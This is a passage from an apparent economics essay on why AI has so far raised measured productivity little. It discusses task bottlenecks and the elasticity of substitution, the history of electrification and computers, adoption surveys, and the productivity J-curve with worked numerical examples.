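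Jones and Tonetti also ask what would have happened if firms had never used machines for any task that people still did in 1950, while the machines kept improving. They calculate that at least 87 percent of the growth in total factor productivity up to 2023 would have been lost. A halt in AI progress would be fairly similar, with the big difference that firms could still find new tasks for existing models. The 87 percent figure is fragile, because it falls to 57 percent with an elasticity of 0.1 and relies on ChatGPT's estimates of how many tasks firms automated and when. If automation was really half as fast as estimated, most of the evidence that machines improved faster than people disappears.

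### When the remaining work becomes more valuable

In the economist Michael Kremer's O-ring theory of production, one badly done task can ruin the whole product. The theory is named after the rubber seal whose failure led to the destruction of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. In *O-Ring Automation*, Gans and Goldfarb (2026) apply the theory to AI. They assume that output equals the qualities of all the tasks multiplied together, and that a worker has a fixed amount of time to divide among them. When a machine takes over a task at some fixed quality, the worker spends the freed time on the remaining tasks and does them better.

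Imas, in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, sets out the algebra. Take a job with five tasks and a worker who spends one day a week on each. Count the quality of each task as 1, so that output is also 1. If AI takes over four tasks, the worker can spend all five days on the fifth and raise its quality to 5. Output then depends heavily on how good the AI is:

- As good as the worker: 1⁴ × 5 = 5
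- 90 percent as good: 0.9⁴ × 5 = 3.3
- Half as good: 0.5⁴ × 5 = 0.3

The first two results are too generous, because five days of thought rarely make a decision five times better than one day does. But the example shows how automation can help a worker. The worker's judgment on the last task now affects the value of everything the AI produces, so an employer may pay more for it. Amodei gave the optimistic version in May 2026, saying that once AI handles nine-tenths of a job, "everyone does the 10 percent of the job." Gans, who quotes him in *The Last Ten Per Cent*, replies that there might be less legal work for lawyers, and so fewer lawyers. The outcome depends partly on whether clients buy much more of a service when it gets cheaper and better.

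The benefit to workers can also end suddenly. *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024) models wages that rise while automation is partial and collapse as it nears completion. A reader of Imas's essay saw the same danger for individual jobs, where workers could become increasingly valuable until their employer no longer needs them. Firms have little reason to pay for automating one task out of twenty if they must still employ someone for the other nineteen, but they have a strong reason to automate the last remaining task.

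If tasks depend on each other, the order in which AI takes them over matters too. Demirer, Horton and Immorlica (2026), in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, study AI that carries out several neighbouring steps in a row. A firm may sensibly let AI do a step that a person does better, because handing that one step back to a person would cost more than the lower quality. Five suitable steps next to each other can therefore be worth more than five scattered through a process. *Workflows and Automation* adds that automating the first few of a group of related tasks may do almost nothing, because people keep doing some of them to stay good at the rest. For example, an accountant who never looks at the invoices may get worse at spotting fraud. In both models, the early gains from AI can poorly predict the gains from automating a whole process.

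### Ways round a bottleneck

Firms can change which tasks their work requires. An insurer that is short of people to judge travel claims could sell a policy that pays a fixed sum whenever a flight lands three hours late. It would then need neither a person nor a better model to judge whether the delay ruined the holiday. Imas gives a physical example, the "dark warehouses" that some companies outside the United States have designed for machines from the start and run with hardly any people. Other services, such as legal defence, are harder to redesign, because a defendant can't choose a simpler kind of trial to suit the lawyer's software.

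New firms have an advantage because they have no existing jobs to rearrange. An earlier version of the chaining paper, by Demirer and colleagues, treats job boundaries as fixed in the short run but lets firms redesign workflows, jobs and their use of AI together in the long run. Factory owners similarly got the most out of electricity after they reorganised their buildings around it. A start-up can organise itself around AI from its first day, by grouping the steps that AI does well and hiring people only for the rest. But it still needs customers, permits and sometimes court decisions. The many new apps that hardly anyone uses suggest that attention can be a bottleneck even when a product costs almost nothing to make.

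Moving people to the remaining work would help a lot, as the last column of the weak-link table shows, but it could take a long time. Korinek and colleagues studied unemployed Americans who found work between 2010 and 2019. Only 19 percent of those from cognitive occupations took a job outside them, and among managers and professionals the share was about 10 percent. More would presumably switch if office jobs became scarce, but a manager who loses their job can't retrain as an electrician or a nurse in a few weeks.

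Inventors also have a strong incentive to work on whatever is limiting production, as Coey (2026) argues in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*. In Jones and Tonetti's model, by contrast, new ideas improve tasks generally, and nobody directs them at the bottlenecks. Coey also suggests treating AI as a growing supply of digital workers, which would relieve the shortage of human workers. If AI progress halted, the incentive would still lead inventors to improve procedures and ordinary machinery, but the digital workers could do only the tasks that existing models can do.

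Some of the work left to people may not limit growth. Restrepo (2025) distinguishes bottleneck work, which growth depends on, from "supplementary" work, which it doesn't. An economy could presumably grow a great deal without any more live theatre. Restrepo concludes that computers will eventually do all the bottleneck work, but this assumes AGI that can perform every economically valuable task, so it doesn't apply to current models.

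### What economists know about the elasticity

Nobody has measured the elasticity between the tasks current models can do and the rest, so researchers borrow estimates from other settings.

In Epoch AI's *Consequences of automating remote work*, Matthew Barnett argues that the elasticity of substitution between remote and in-person work is high. About a third of American workers switched to remote work during the pandemic, yet GDP fell by only 9.2 percent between the end of 2019 and the second quarter of 2020. He reasons that output should have fallen much further if remote work were a poor substitute for in-person work. He calculates that automating all remote work would make the economy more than ten times larger if the elasticity is 10, and roughly double it if the elasticity is 0.5, which he considers too pessimistic. Both results assume that half the displaced workers move to other tasks.

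*Comment on Barnett (2025)* objects that the work people moved online was the easiest to move, and that government spending propped up output. It also shows why a high elasticity may not last. In its example, an economy consists of accountants, who mostly need remote work, and bricklayers, who mostly need people on site. At first, customers readily switch from one service to the other as prices change, and the overall elasticity is about 10. But each trade needs some of both kinds of work. As remote work becomes a thousand times more plentiful, the need for on-site work limits output, which levels off at 2.3 times its starting point.

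| What firms substitute | Estimated elasticity | Cited by |
|---|---|---|
| Materials from different industries | Close to 0 | *Comment on Barnett (2025)* |
| Capital and labour | About 0.3 on average, 0.4–0.7 in recent studies | Jones and Tonetti |
| Three broad groups of occupations | 0.5 | Korinek and colleagues |
| Skilled and unskilled labour | Mostly 1–3, perhaps 4 after correcting for publication bias | Epoch AI |
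| Remote and in-person work | 12.9, which Barnett himself distrusts | Epoch AI |

Jones and Tonetti treat estimates of the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour as an upper limit, because firms can also respond to cheap machines by using them for new tasks. But *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) notes that some studies put even this elasticity above one, and that a figure for the whole economy is weak evidence of substitution within a firm. The choice of method can also determine whether an estimate falls above or below one. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) uses 27 observations to estimate the elasticity between computing power and researchers at AI companies. One specification gives 2.58, and another gives −0.10, which is best read as zero.

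A value below one seems more likely for the next few years, while firms keep roughly their current products and jobs. The value could be higher over decades, because redesigning a product is a way of substituting one kind of work for another.

The elasticity has little effect on cautious estimates of what current models could add, provided people can use the time they save. If AI saves 30 percent of the time on 14 percent of work, output rises by 4.4 percent with an elasticity of zero and 5.1 percent with an elasticity of one. The elasticity matters more when the savings are larger. If AI saves 80 percent of the time on 44 percent of work, output rises by 54 percent with an elasticity of zero and 103 percent with an elasticity of one. Anthropic's January estimate is also sensitive to the elasticity because it assumes large savings per task. Before any adjustment for failures, the estimate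 is 1.8 percentage points of extra productivity growth a year with an elasticity of one, 0.7 to 0.9 points with 0.5, and 2.2 to 2.6 points with 1.5.

### What "80 percent of the job" leaves open

Suppose current models could do tasks that take up 80 percent of the hours in a typical office job. If the employee could spend the freed hours on the other 20 percent, output might rise as much as fivefold. If the other 20 percent needed a specialist who was already fully booked, output might not rise at all, though the firm could still cut staff. If the firm could redesign the product so that nobody had to do the other 20 percent, the whole job could disappear.

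Optimists who expect a large economic effect because AI can do a high share of tasks also need to explain what happens to the remaining work. Sceptics can't conclude from small effects so far that the models are far from good enough, because a model that lacks one small but essential ability could leave nearly as many people in their jobs as a much weaker model would. If the missing ability is learning on the job, as Patel believes, a model that had it could produce gains that years of integrating today's models would not.

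The work AI cannot do may also be hard to identify in advance. In June 2025, Narayanan wrote that the number of radiologists was still growing even though he knew of no task at which they beat AI (quoted in Willison, 2025). He suspected that most people couldn't divide their own job into a set of tasks that covers the whole job, and that they think other people's jobs can be fully automated task by task because they know less about them.

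## Why new technologies take years to raise output

Factories began driving machines with electric motors in the 1880s, but American manufacturing did not become much more productive until the 1920s. Economists often cite this history to explain why AI has had little effect on output so far. They call electricity a general-purpose technology, meaning one that is widely used, keeps improving and prompts further inventions. Carollo, Crane and colleagues at the Federal Reserve judge in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (2026) that AI appears to have all three characteristics.

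### Electric motors in old factories

*From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) describes how factories worked before electricity. A steam engine or water wheel turned shafts that hung from the ceiling, and leather belts carried the power down to the machines. The machines had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts. The shafts turned all day, even when workers were using only a few machines, and if a shaft broke, every machine in the room could stop.

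The first owners to install electric motors mostly kept the shafts and belts and replaced only the engine. In 1895, a single motor in the basement of a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, drove 1,200 looms this way. In the 1890s some factories also gave each group of machines its own motor and a shorter shaft. General Electric's plant in Schenectady used 43 motors to turn about a mile of shafting. This arrangement typically saved 20 to 25 percent of the coal, but fuel was at most about 3 percent of the cost of a product, so the saving was less than 1 percent of that cost.

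The large gains came when each machine had its own motor. Owners could then arrange the machines in the order of the work, run cranes where the shafts had been and stop one machine without stopping the rest. In 1901 the engineer F. B. Crocker summarised reports from manufacturers whose output had often risen by 20 or 30 percent with the same floor space, machinery and workers. The reports came from enthusiasts at technical meetings, so the typical factory probably gained less. But the superintendent of the Baldwin Locomotive Works said he would have installed electric drive even if it had needed several times as much power.

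The table uses Devine's figures for American manufacturing, with productivity set to 100 in 1899.

| Year | Electric motors' share of power for driving machinery | Output per hour worked | Output per unit of capital |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1899 | Under 5% | 100 | 100 |
| 1909 | About 25% | 114 | 85 |
| 1919 | 53% | 128 | 70 |
| 1929 | 78% | 220 | 107 |

By 1919 electric motors provided more than half the power in manufacturing, yet output per hour had grown by only about 1.2 percent a year. Over the next ten years it grew by 5.6 percent a year. David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, found that growth in total factor productivity also rose, from less than 1 percent a year for about three decades to more than 5 percent. Growth sped up in 13 of the 14 main branches of manufacturing, so a few isolated inventions can't explain it.

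David and Wright think the delay was mostly due to old factories that were still worth running. It rarely paid to scrap a working plant just to get a better layout, so many owners waited until they needed a new one. Toolmakers also had to adapt their products. In 1904, several of the largest lathe manufacturers had adapted only 30 percent of their range to individual motors. Some factories never changed. In 1962, a shoe factory in Maine was still using an electric motor to turn its old shafts.

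Electricity was only one cause of the productivity growth of the 1920s. Mass immigration from Europe ended, and according to David and Wright, industrial wages were 50 to 70 percent higher after 1920, relative to prices, than a decade earlier. This gave firms a strong reason to use their workers more productively.

Electrical technology also improved a great deal during the delay. Steam turbines made power cheaper, and alternating current made it practical to send power over long distances. In 1909 factories still generated most of the electricity for their motors, but by 1919 they bought most of it from power companies. If electrical engineering had stopped advancing in 1890, factory owners could still have rearranged their machines, but only with expensive power and limited motors. The history of electricity is therefore good evidence that reorganisation matters, but much weaker evidence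 that an early version of a technology is enough.

### Computers and Solow's remark

In July 1987 the economist Robert Solow wrote, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." This puzzle, known as the productivity paradox or the Solow paradox, then got worse for a while. *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth* (David, 2000) reports that American labour productivity grew by only 0.83 percent a year from 1988 to 1996, compared with about 3.1 percent from 1950 to 1972.

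In 1990 David proposed that computers were following the path of the dynamo, the machine that generates electricity. In a 2000 paper, he supported the comparison with figures from the economists Dale Jorgenson and Kevin Stiroh. They estimated that computers provided 0.56 percent of the work done by business equipment in 1979, 4.9 percent in 1985 and 13.8 percent in 1990. Electric motors' share of factory power had risen from about 5 percent in 1899 to 11 percent in 1904. On this comparison, Solow was looking for gains from computers at a stage when factories hadn't yet seen them from electricity either.

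David also looked at how firms used personal computers. In the 1970s a firm could buy a machine designed for one task, such as producing contracts or insurance forms. Personal computers were more flexible, so they replaced these machines in the 1980s. Employees used them to make better-looking reports and presentations, but the organisation of work changed little. Many firms even used them as terminals for their old mainframes, much as factories had used electric motors to turn their old shafts. Employees also lost time installing, learning and fiddling with new software.

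An employee who uses a chatbot to polish a report is in much the same position. The report may be better, but the firm doesn't produce more unless somebody needed a better report or the employee does something useful with the time saved.

Productivity growth picked up in the late 1990s. When David wrote in January 2000, labour productivity was again growing at about 2 percent a year, but many economists still suspected the upswing was temporary. The faster growth lasted until the mid-2000s, so computers seem to have raised the growth rate for roughly a decade rather than permanently.

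Slow reorganisation is only one explanation of the paradox. Computers were also a small part of all capital in the 1980s. The statistics left out some of their benefits, such as booking a flight by telephone at any hour, and much of firms' investment in new procedures, which the next section covers.

David warned that a new technology is not guaranteed to raise output. Firms can spend years on ways of working that they later abandon. People easily forget this when they compare AI with electricity, because they remember electricity as a success. In 1987, nobody could have told from the productivity statistics alone whether computers were a delayed success or a disappointment.

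### What the studies of adoption lags measure

*An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2010) gives the best-known estimate of how slowly technologies spread. In its data on 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries, countries adopted a technology an average of 45 years after its invention.

Records of when a technology first reached a country are often poor, so Comin and Hobijn inferred the date from how its use grew. Use typically rises steeply soon after a technology arrives and then levels off. If use is still rising steeply in a country, the technology probably arrived there late. For steam and motor ships, an earlier version of their paper (2008) gives dates of 1813 for the United States, 1868 for Argentina, 1901 for Japan and 1959 for Nigeria. The method produced plausible and precise dates in only about two-thirds of cases.

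The lags have become much shorter. In the earlier version, a technology invented ten years later reached countries 4.3 years faster. *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?* (Fink, Menéndez and Raffo, 2026) extended the work to 31 technologies and found average lags of 49 years for electricity, 14 for personal computers, 6 for the internet and 2 for 4G mobile networks.

We can't infer from the averages that AI will need 45 years, or only two, to raise American output. They include many poor countries, where technologies tend to arrive late. They also measure the time until a technology arrives, while the Solow paradox was about what happens afterwards. Personal computers reached American offices quickly, but the productivity gains came later.

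Fink and colleagues measured 4G by the number of people within reach of a network, whether or not they used it, but measured most older technologies by actual use or the amount of equipment. Across all 31 technologies, developing countries used a technology about 53 percent as intensively as rich countries did, even after it had arrived. AI has arrived with hardly any lag in places where people can open a chatbot on their phones, but that is weak evidence of how much work they will do with it.

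### Why Narayanan and Kapoor expect decades

Narayanan and Kapoor, who call AI a "normal technology", expect its transformative effects to take decades. They think that however fast the models improve, people and institutions will limit the pace of new products, training, organisational changes and new rules. They point out that even the industrial revolution brought average growth of less than 3 percent a year, and that it changed the world because this growth continued for decades.

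They therefore think that a declaration of AGI should not change anyone's business plans. They imagine a much more competent version of o3, which OpenAI released in 2025. It can find any web page it needs and run any program, so it plays superhuman chess by downloading a chess engine. They accept that it might meet some definitions of AGI, but they expect it to fail at many real jobs, partly because it couldn't learn new skills from experience. Their forecast thus rests partly on a lack of ability, as Patel's does, and partly on slow diffusion.

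Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that some limits have nothing to do with AI's ability. An AI can't do everything a medical researcher does unless people allow it to run large experiments on patients, which they think people shouldn't and won't do. They admit this is an extreme case, but say similar obstacles exist in virtually every job.

Software has calculated wages for decades without special permission, so that claim seems too strong. The obstacles are probably much smaller in routine office work than in medicine.

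Many optimists share the premise that deployment is the bottleneck. OpenAI's talk of a capability overhang depends on it, as does an essay Mollick wrote for *The Economist*. According to Microsoft's summary, Mollick blames IT rules, cautious procedures and the habit of fitting AI into existing structures. If these are the main obstacles and managers can remove them, existing models could have large effects within a few years. Narayanan and Kapoor look at similar obstacles and conclude that the effects will take decades. The premise is compatible with both forecasts, which differ on how long the obstacles will last.

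Microsoft, which sells AI to businesses, disagrees with Mollick about some of these obstacles. It argues that a firm needs permissions, connections to company data and records of what agents did to use AI widely. If so, a good part of the delay is necessary work that firms can't simply skip.

### Access, occasional use and reliance

OpenAI reported more than a billion weekly users in September 2026, less than four years after it released ChatGPT, while electric motors took about 35 years to provide half the power in American factories. These figures aren't directly comparable, because the first includes people who only ask ChatGPT for one recipe a week, and the second measures a share of all factory power.

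Surveys of how often people use AI give a more modest picture. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?* reports that 62 percent of people used generative AI at work or in private in May 2026. Nearly 90 percent of these users use it every week, but only a quarter use it every day. If both figures describe the same population, about 16 percent of people are daily users. Two surveys of use at work show rates approaching 50 percent, while another shows a decline.

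In the census survey that Korinek and colleagues cite, 18 percent of firms use AI. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* uses the same survey and reports that the share rises to 32 percent when firms are weighted by number of employees, and to between 50 and 60 percent among very large firms in information, professional services and finance. But 57 percent of the firms that use AI do so in three or fewer business functions, and a firm can count as using AI in sales if its staff draft a few emails with it.

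AI use is growing quickly in some firms. Chatterji and colleagues found that organisations that had bought ChatGPT Enterprise by June 2025 were generating roughly four times as much text with it nine months later. Longer answers or more user accounts could explain part of the increase. Early-career employees sent many more messages than senior ones, so the people with the authority to reorganise a firm's work may have the least experience of what AI can do.

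None of these surveys measures whether firms rely on AI in their core work. A reasonable test of reliance is what would happen if the AI stopped working. A factory stopped when its steam engine broke down, but most offices could presumably carry on for a day without a chatbot, although some software teams would struggle. Carollo and colleagues conclude that most firms use AI not very intensively or not at all. Access to AI has spread extremely fast and occasional use fairly fast, but reliance on it still seems rare outside software.

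### Which delays AI shortens

AI makes it much easier to try out new applications. A toolmaker had to redesign a lathe to suit an electric motor, while an office worker can describe a new task to a model and see how well it does. Chatterji and colleagues found employees using ChatGPT for research, planning, data analysis and much else within six months of their firm adopting it. But personal computers were flexible too, and people took years to find the uses that raised output. Narayanan and Kapoor noted in 2025 that nobody had released a useful agent for booking travel, though people find the task easy. AI has clearly shortened the time it takes to build an application, but there is less evidence that it has shortened the search for valuable ones.

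AI shortens the purchase stage of adoption the most. A firm can subscribe for a month without scrapping a building or a machine, because the AI companies pay for the data centres. Yet the firms in the census survey expected adoption to rise only from 18 to 22 percent within six months. Price can't be the main obstacle for the rest, since a trial costs very little. Many small firms may not see a use for AI.

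The time needed for training is harder to judge. People can use a model in ordinary language and ask it for help, which they could not do with a 1980s spreadsheet. Learning when to trust its answers takes longer. The experienced programmers in METR's first trial believed that AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down. Some of what people learn also becomes outdated when a new model arrives. If progress halted, this problem would largely disappear, and employees might learn to use the existing models better than they do now.

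Reorganising work around electricity took decades, partly because factory owners had to wait for new buildings. Offices can change faster. Microsoft describes a programme that gave its product development teams three weeks, coaches and shared AI tools to map and redesign their work. Microsoft reports no measured gains from it, and software teams are unusually easy to reorganise. Agents can help with some of this work, such as writing down procedures or connecting two programs, but they can't make two departments agree on who is responsible for a mistake.

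Factories also needed outside help. In 1905 the Detroit Edison Company offered to lend motors to manufacturers and install them without charging for the engineering, because switching to electricity didn't automatically make a factory more productive. OpenAI's deployment company sells a similar service today. The motors worked well, so needing outside engineers doesn't by itself show that a technology is inadequate.

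AI shows little sign of shortening delays caused by regulation and liability. A model can draft an application for approval, but the regulator still has to decide, and an insurer may want years of claims data before it covers an agent's mistakes. Governments can also speed up adoption. David and Wright explain that American power companies grew faster once state regulation freed them from town governments and let them build regional networks.

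The last source of delay is the time fast firms take to replace slow ones. Power companies found it easier to sell electricity to new factories than to old ones with their own generators. Start-ups have a similar advantage with AI. Chatterji and colleagues cite research by Kim and Koning showing that start-ups built around AI are smaller and have fewer layers of management than comparable firms. That finding doesn't show that they are taking customers from older competitors. American public companies that buy ChatGPT Enterprise are larger and more valuable than those that don't, so in some industries the established firms may be the fast ones. Elsewhere, a slow firm with loyal customers could last as long as the shoe factory in Maine.

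Nobody has measured how long AI takes to raise output. Electricity took about 35 years from its first use in factories to the surge in productivity, and personal computers took roughly 15, counting from the early 1980s. Two cases are too few to establish a trend, but AI avoids the slowest part of electrification, the wait for new buildings and machines. Economists often assume that AI adoption will take ten years, which therefore seems plausible for office work. Several decades seems too long unless laws or missing abilities delay adoption. A forecast of two or three years would need evidence that ordinary firms can reorganise much faster than they used to, and so far most of that evidence comes from software.

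## The productivity J-curve

While a firm is reorganising, its productivity figures can understate its real performance. If a company pays a team to build an office building, statisticians count the building as output, but if it pays the same team to redesign how the company works, they count the cost of the team and no new asset. The economist Chad Syverson makes this comparison in a 2026 essay for the Economic Innovation Group, a Washington think tank.

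*The Productivity J-Curve* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2021) models this effect for general-purpose technologies, such as electricity and computers, which firms can exploit fully only after investing heavily in intangibles such as new procedures and skills. While firms are rapidly increasing that investment, measured productivity is too low because the statistics leave out the intangibles people are producing. Later it is too high, because the intangibles help to produce ordinary goods and services but the statistics don't count them as inputs. On a graph, the error first dips below zero and then rises above it, roughly like a J.

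If AI is following this path, existing models could already be creating value that will appear in the statistics only years from now.

### A firm in three years

Suppose a firm has 100 workers who produce goods worth 100 a year. In the second year, ten of them stop making goods and redesign the firm's procedures around AI. The firm's recorded output falls to 90, but it has also produced new procedures worth the 10 they cost. In the third year all 100 workers make goods again, and the new procedures raise output to 104.

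| Year | Recorded output | Recorded inputs | Measured productivity | Output including procedures | Inputs including procedures | True productivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: before | 100 | 100 | 1.00 | 100 | 100 | 1.00 |
| 2: redesign | 90 | 100 | 0.90 | 100 | 100 | 1.00 |
| 3: payoff | 104 | 100 | 1.04 | 104 | 104 | 1.00 |

Measured productivity rises by almost 16 percent between the second and third years, although true productivity never changes. The firm is earning a return on an investment, as it could have by buying a machine. If the procedures add 4 a year for three years, the firm gets back 12 on the 10 it invested, a return of about 10 percent a year.

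The extra 4 is still real, since the staff produce more per hour than before and customers get more goods. The only mistake is in total factor productivity, where the gain shows up as greater efficiency because the statistics leave out the capital that helped produce it. A J-curve would appear even if AI didn't raise true productivity, though it might do so if the procedures bring in far more than they cost.

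### The size of the error

An earlier draft, Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson's *The Productivity J-Curve* (2018), derives the error from growth accounting, which divides the growth of output into the contributions of the various inputs and a remainder called total factor productivity growth. For one type of measured capital, such as software, the error is

*measured growth − true growth = (λ/z − 1) × (zI/Y) × (g_K − g_I)*

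where

- *z* is the price of one unit of the measured investment;
- *λ* is the value of that unit once the firm has installed it, including the training and reorganisation that go with it and the cost of disruption, so that *λ/z − 1* is the hidden investment per dollar of measured investment;
- *I* is the amount of measured investment and *Y* is measured output, so that *zI/Y* is the share of output that firms invest in this type of capital;
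- *g_K* is the growth rate of the capital stock and *g_I* is the growth rate of investment.

Suppose firms spend 2 percent of output on software, and another $9 on training and reorganisation for every dollar of software. If software investment grows by 8 percent a year and the stock of software by 5 percent, the error in measured productivity growth is 9 × 0.02 × (0.05 − 0.08) = −0.0054, so official figures understate growth by 0.54 percentage points a year. If investment growth later slows to 2 percent while the stock still grows by 5 percent, official figures overstate productivity growth by the same amount.

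When investment in hidden capital grows at the same rate as the stock of it, the error disappears, however much firms spend. In the draft, this was true of research and development, where hidden investment is large but spending has grown so steadily that the correction hardly changes the productivity figures. The error also shrinks if firms use hidden capital to make more hidden capital, as they would if their AI agents wrote the procedures for other agents.

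### Estimating hidden capital from share prices

Since firms don't record most of this capital, Brynjolfsson and colleagues inferred its value from what investors pay for companies. If a company lists assets of $1 billion and the stock market values it at $1.5 billion, the extra $500 million could reflect well-trained staff and good procedures. The draft compares the market values of American public companies from 1961 to 2017 with their listed assets and their accumulated spending on research. Each dollar of listed assets was associated with about one dollar of market value, and each dollar of accumulated research spending with two to three dollars.

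For software and computer hardware, the three economists had no comparable data on individual firms. In most of the draft's calculations, they assumed $10 of market value for each dollar invested, based on an earlier estimate of about $12. That estimate had a standard error of $4, so the true figure could plausibly be between $4 and $20.

In the published version, Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that correcting for intangibles related to hardware and software put total factor productivity 15.9 percent above the official level by the end of 2017. This estimate depends on investors having valued the companies correctly, since a high share price can reflect either intangible capital or excessive optimism. Wang and Chen (2026) warn in *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* that a price far above an analyst's estimate doesn't prove there is a bubble, because the analyst may have left out intangibles.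 They conclude that AI is a real technological revolution with bubbles in some parts of the market. Using today's share prices to measure AI's intangible capital would therefore risk counting part of those bubbles as capital.

A higher level of productivity also doesn't explain a period of slow growth. The draft tested whether hidden capital could account for the American slowdown after 2004, but hidden capital didn't explain it. Measured total factor productivity growth fell from 1.63 percent a year in 1995–2004 to 0.40 percent in 2005–2017. With the correction, it fell from 2.53 to 0.85 percent, a larger drop. The exact numbers are out of date, since the draft put the total correction for 2017 at 22 percent instead of 15.9. But the result is still a reason not to assume that a decade of slow growth is the bottom of a J-curve.

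### Losses and recoveries in American factories

The most detailed evidence on individual firms comes from manufacturing. For *The Rise of Industrial AI in America* (2025), McElheran, Yang and colleagues worked with the US Census Bureau on a 2021 survey of factories and separate data on about 55,000 manufacturing firms. Brynjolfsson is a co-author, so the study is not fully independent of the original model.

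The AI in these factories was older than ChatGPT. It included cameras that check products for defects and software that helps schedule production or maintain equipment. *The Adoption of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports that only 22.8 percent of factories had any AI in 2021, and that a factory's earlier productivity did not predict whether it would adopt AI.

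Well-run factories might still adopt AI sooner, which would make its effect look better than it is, so McElheran and colleagues estimated the initial effect in three ways. Each estimate is the change in total factor productivity associated with one standard deviation more AI use.

| Comparison | Initial loss |
|---|---|
| Factories in 2021, allowing for differences in size, industry, equipment, management and other technology | 1.33% |
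| The same firms in 2012 and 2017 | About 2% |
| Factories that adopted AI only because they had the expertise | About 44% |

The 44 percent productivity loss applies to about 3 percent of the factories studied, those where expertise made the difference between using a lot of AI and using little, so it is not the typical loss from adopting AI. These factories were 60 percent less likely than the average factory to be highly digitised, so they probably had poor data for the AI to learn from. The estimate also assumes that AI expertise affects productivity only by leading to more AI use. Some evidence supports this assumption, since expertise made no clear difference to productivity in the types of factory where it didn't lead to more AI use.

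The abstract of an earlier version of *The Rise of Industrial AI in America* called the results "causal evidence", but the December 2025 version says the paper does not try to produce definitive causal estimates.

McElheran and colleagues attribute the losses mainly to real disruption, whereas the dip in the original model is mostly an accounting error. Factories that adopted AI accumulated more half-finished goods, bought more robots and cut staff. In the earlier example, such a firm might record 85 in the second year, because it loses 5 to confusion on top of the 10 it invests.

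Older factories did worst. Those at least 25 years old often dropped management practices that had worked well, such as reviewing performance figures with ordinary employees. The researchers calculate that this could explain about half of the productivity loss in these factories. A firm that has lost useful practices may not get them back just by waiting.

Firms that used AI in 2017 and were still in the data in 2021 recovered, growing faster than other firms in sales, employment and output per worker. The gains were larger for young firms. Among younger factories, one standard deviation more AI use was associated with about 2 percent more growth in labour productivity between 2017 and 2021. Firms that were trying to enter new markets or create new products also had smaller initial losses.

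This pattern is consistent with a J-curve, but it is not conclusive. Faster growth after a dip isn't enough to show a net gain, since a firm that loses 2 percent and then grows by an extra 2 percent is only back to about where it started. The two figures also can't be added, because they come from different measures of productivity. The growth figures leave out firms that closed. If 20 of 100 equal-sized adopters closed and the other 80 grew by 5 percent, the survivors would look successful although the group as a whole had shrunk by 16 percent. And because the data don't include the year in which each firm adopted AI, the researchers couldn't tell how long the dip lasted.

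*Does Artificial Intelligence benefit UK businesses?* (Hainsworth, 2023) found no statistically significant effect of AI on labour productivity among 457 UK firms from 2015 to 2019. This result is hard to interpret. The firms may have been in an early dip, or AI may not have helped them. The result could also come from a problem with the data. The survey asked about AI only in 2019, and Hainsworth assumed that any firm using it then had used it since 2015, so there was no data from before adoption to compare with.

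### Early evidence on generative AI

Generative AI is too recent for anyone to have followed firms through ten years of using it, but some evidence from software looks like the beginning of a J-curve. Farrag cites a 2024 Google report in which a 25 percent increase in AI adoption was associated with a 7.2 percent fall in software delivery stability. METR's two trials also fit the pattern, because AI slowed developers down in the first and seemed to speed up those who returned for the second. But the returning developers also had better models by then, so it isn't possible to tell how much of the change came from practice.

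Syverson's 2026 essay for the Economic Innovation Group compares how much each sector's contribution to American productivity growth changed between 2007–2019 and 2019–2025 with how many of its firms used AI in 2025. Sectors that used more AI improved more on average, but there are so few sectors that this could easily be chance. The correlation more than doubles without retail, where productivity growth sped up despite little use of AI, though Syverson admits that leaving retail out is statistically questionable.

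The J-curve is hard to test by comparing sectors. Sectors that use AI heavily should look worse on productivity than others at first and better later, so either result could fit, depending on how far along the curve they are. Sectors also differ in many ways besides their use of AI.

### What would count against the explanation

Syverson writes that slow measured growth would not show that AI has no effect, even if it persisted while AI spread widely, and this follows from the model. But slow growth isn't evidence for a J-curve either, because a useless technology also produces an early dip. If the redesign in the example turns out to be worthless, the firm records 100, then 90, then 100 again, and its accounts in the second year are the same as those of a firm whose redesign will succeed.

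The dip can also last a long time. According to the 2018 draft, the software dip began in the 1990s and was still going in 2017, because firms kept increasing their investment. An explanation that allows more than 20 years of disappointing figures is difficult to disprove by waiting, and a manager could give it every year for a project that had failed. It is also convenient for people who sell AI projects. Barr (2026), in *The AI Transformation Gap Index (AITG)*, a consultant's method for scoring companies, calls the J-curve the "definitive answer" to the question of where the returns on AI are.

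Still, the explanation can be checked, for example by estimating how much hidden investment it requires. In the draft, Brynjolfsson and colleagues asked how much would be needed for AI to explain why American growth was 0.55 percentage points lower in 2010–2017 than in 2000–2007. The missing output came to about $107 billion a year, while companies had invested $26 billion to $39 billion in AI in 2016. Firms would therefore have needed to invest a hidden $2.70 to $4.10 for every dollar they visibly spent on AI. The three economists thought this was plausible for 2017 but not for earlier years.

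However, hidden investment lowers measured growth only while it is rising. To hide one percentage point of growth every year, it has to rise by about 1 percent of GDP every year, so after five years firms would be putting 5 percent of GDP into it. If all of this were staff time, it would take up about one working hour in eleven, since pay is only a little over half of GDP. Korinek and colleagues estimate that people used AI for only 1.4 percent of all work in mid-2026. A J-curve could easily hide a tenth of a percentage point of growth a year, but it is hard to believe that one is already hiding a boom.

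The draft suggests another test, under which a technology qualifies as general-purpose at a given time only if investment in it generates economically significant intangibles. It proposes looking for these intangibles in share prices, but training hours, consultants' bills and the number of staff assigned to AI projects would be better evidence, because they don't depend on investors' moods. If firms were spending very little on these, there would be hardly any hidden investment, and AI's small measured effect would need a different explanation. High spending would be harder to interpret, since firms can also spend heavily on projects that fail.

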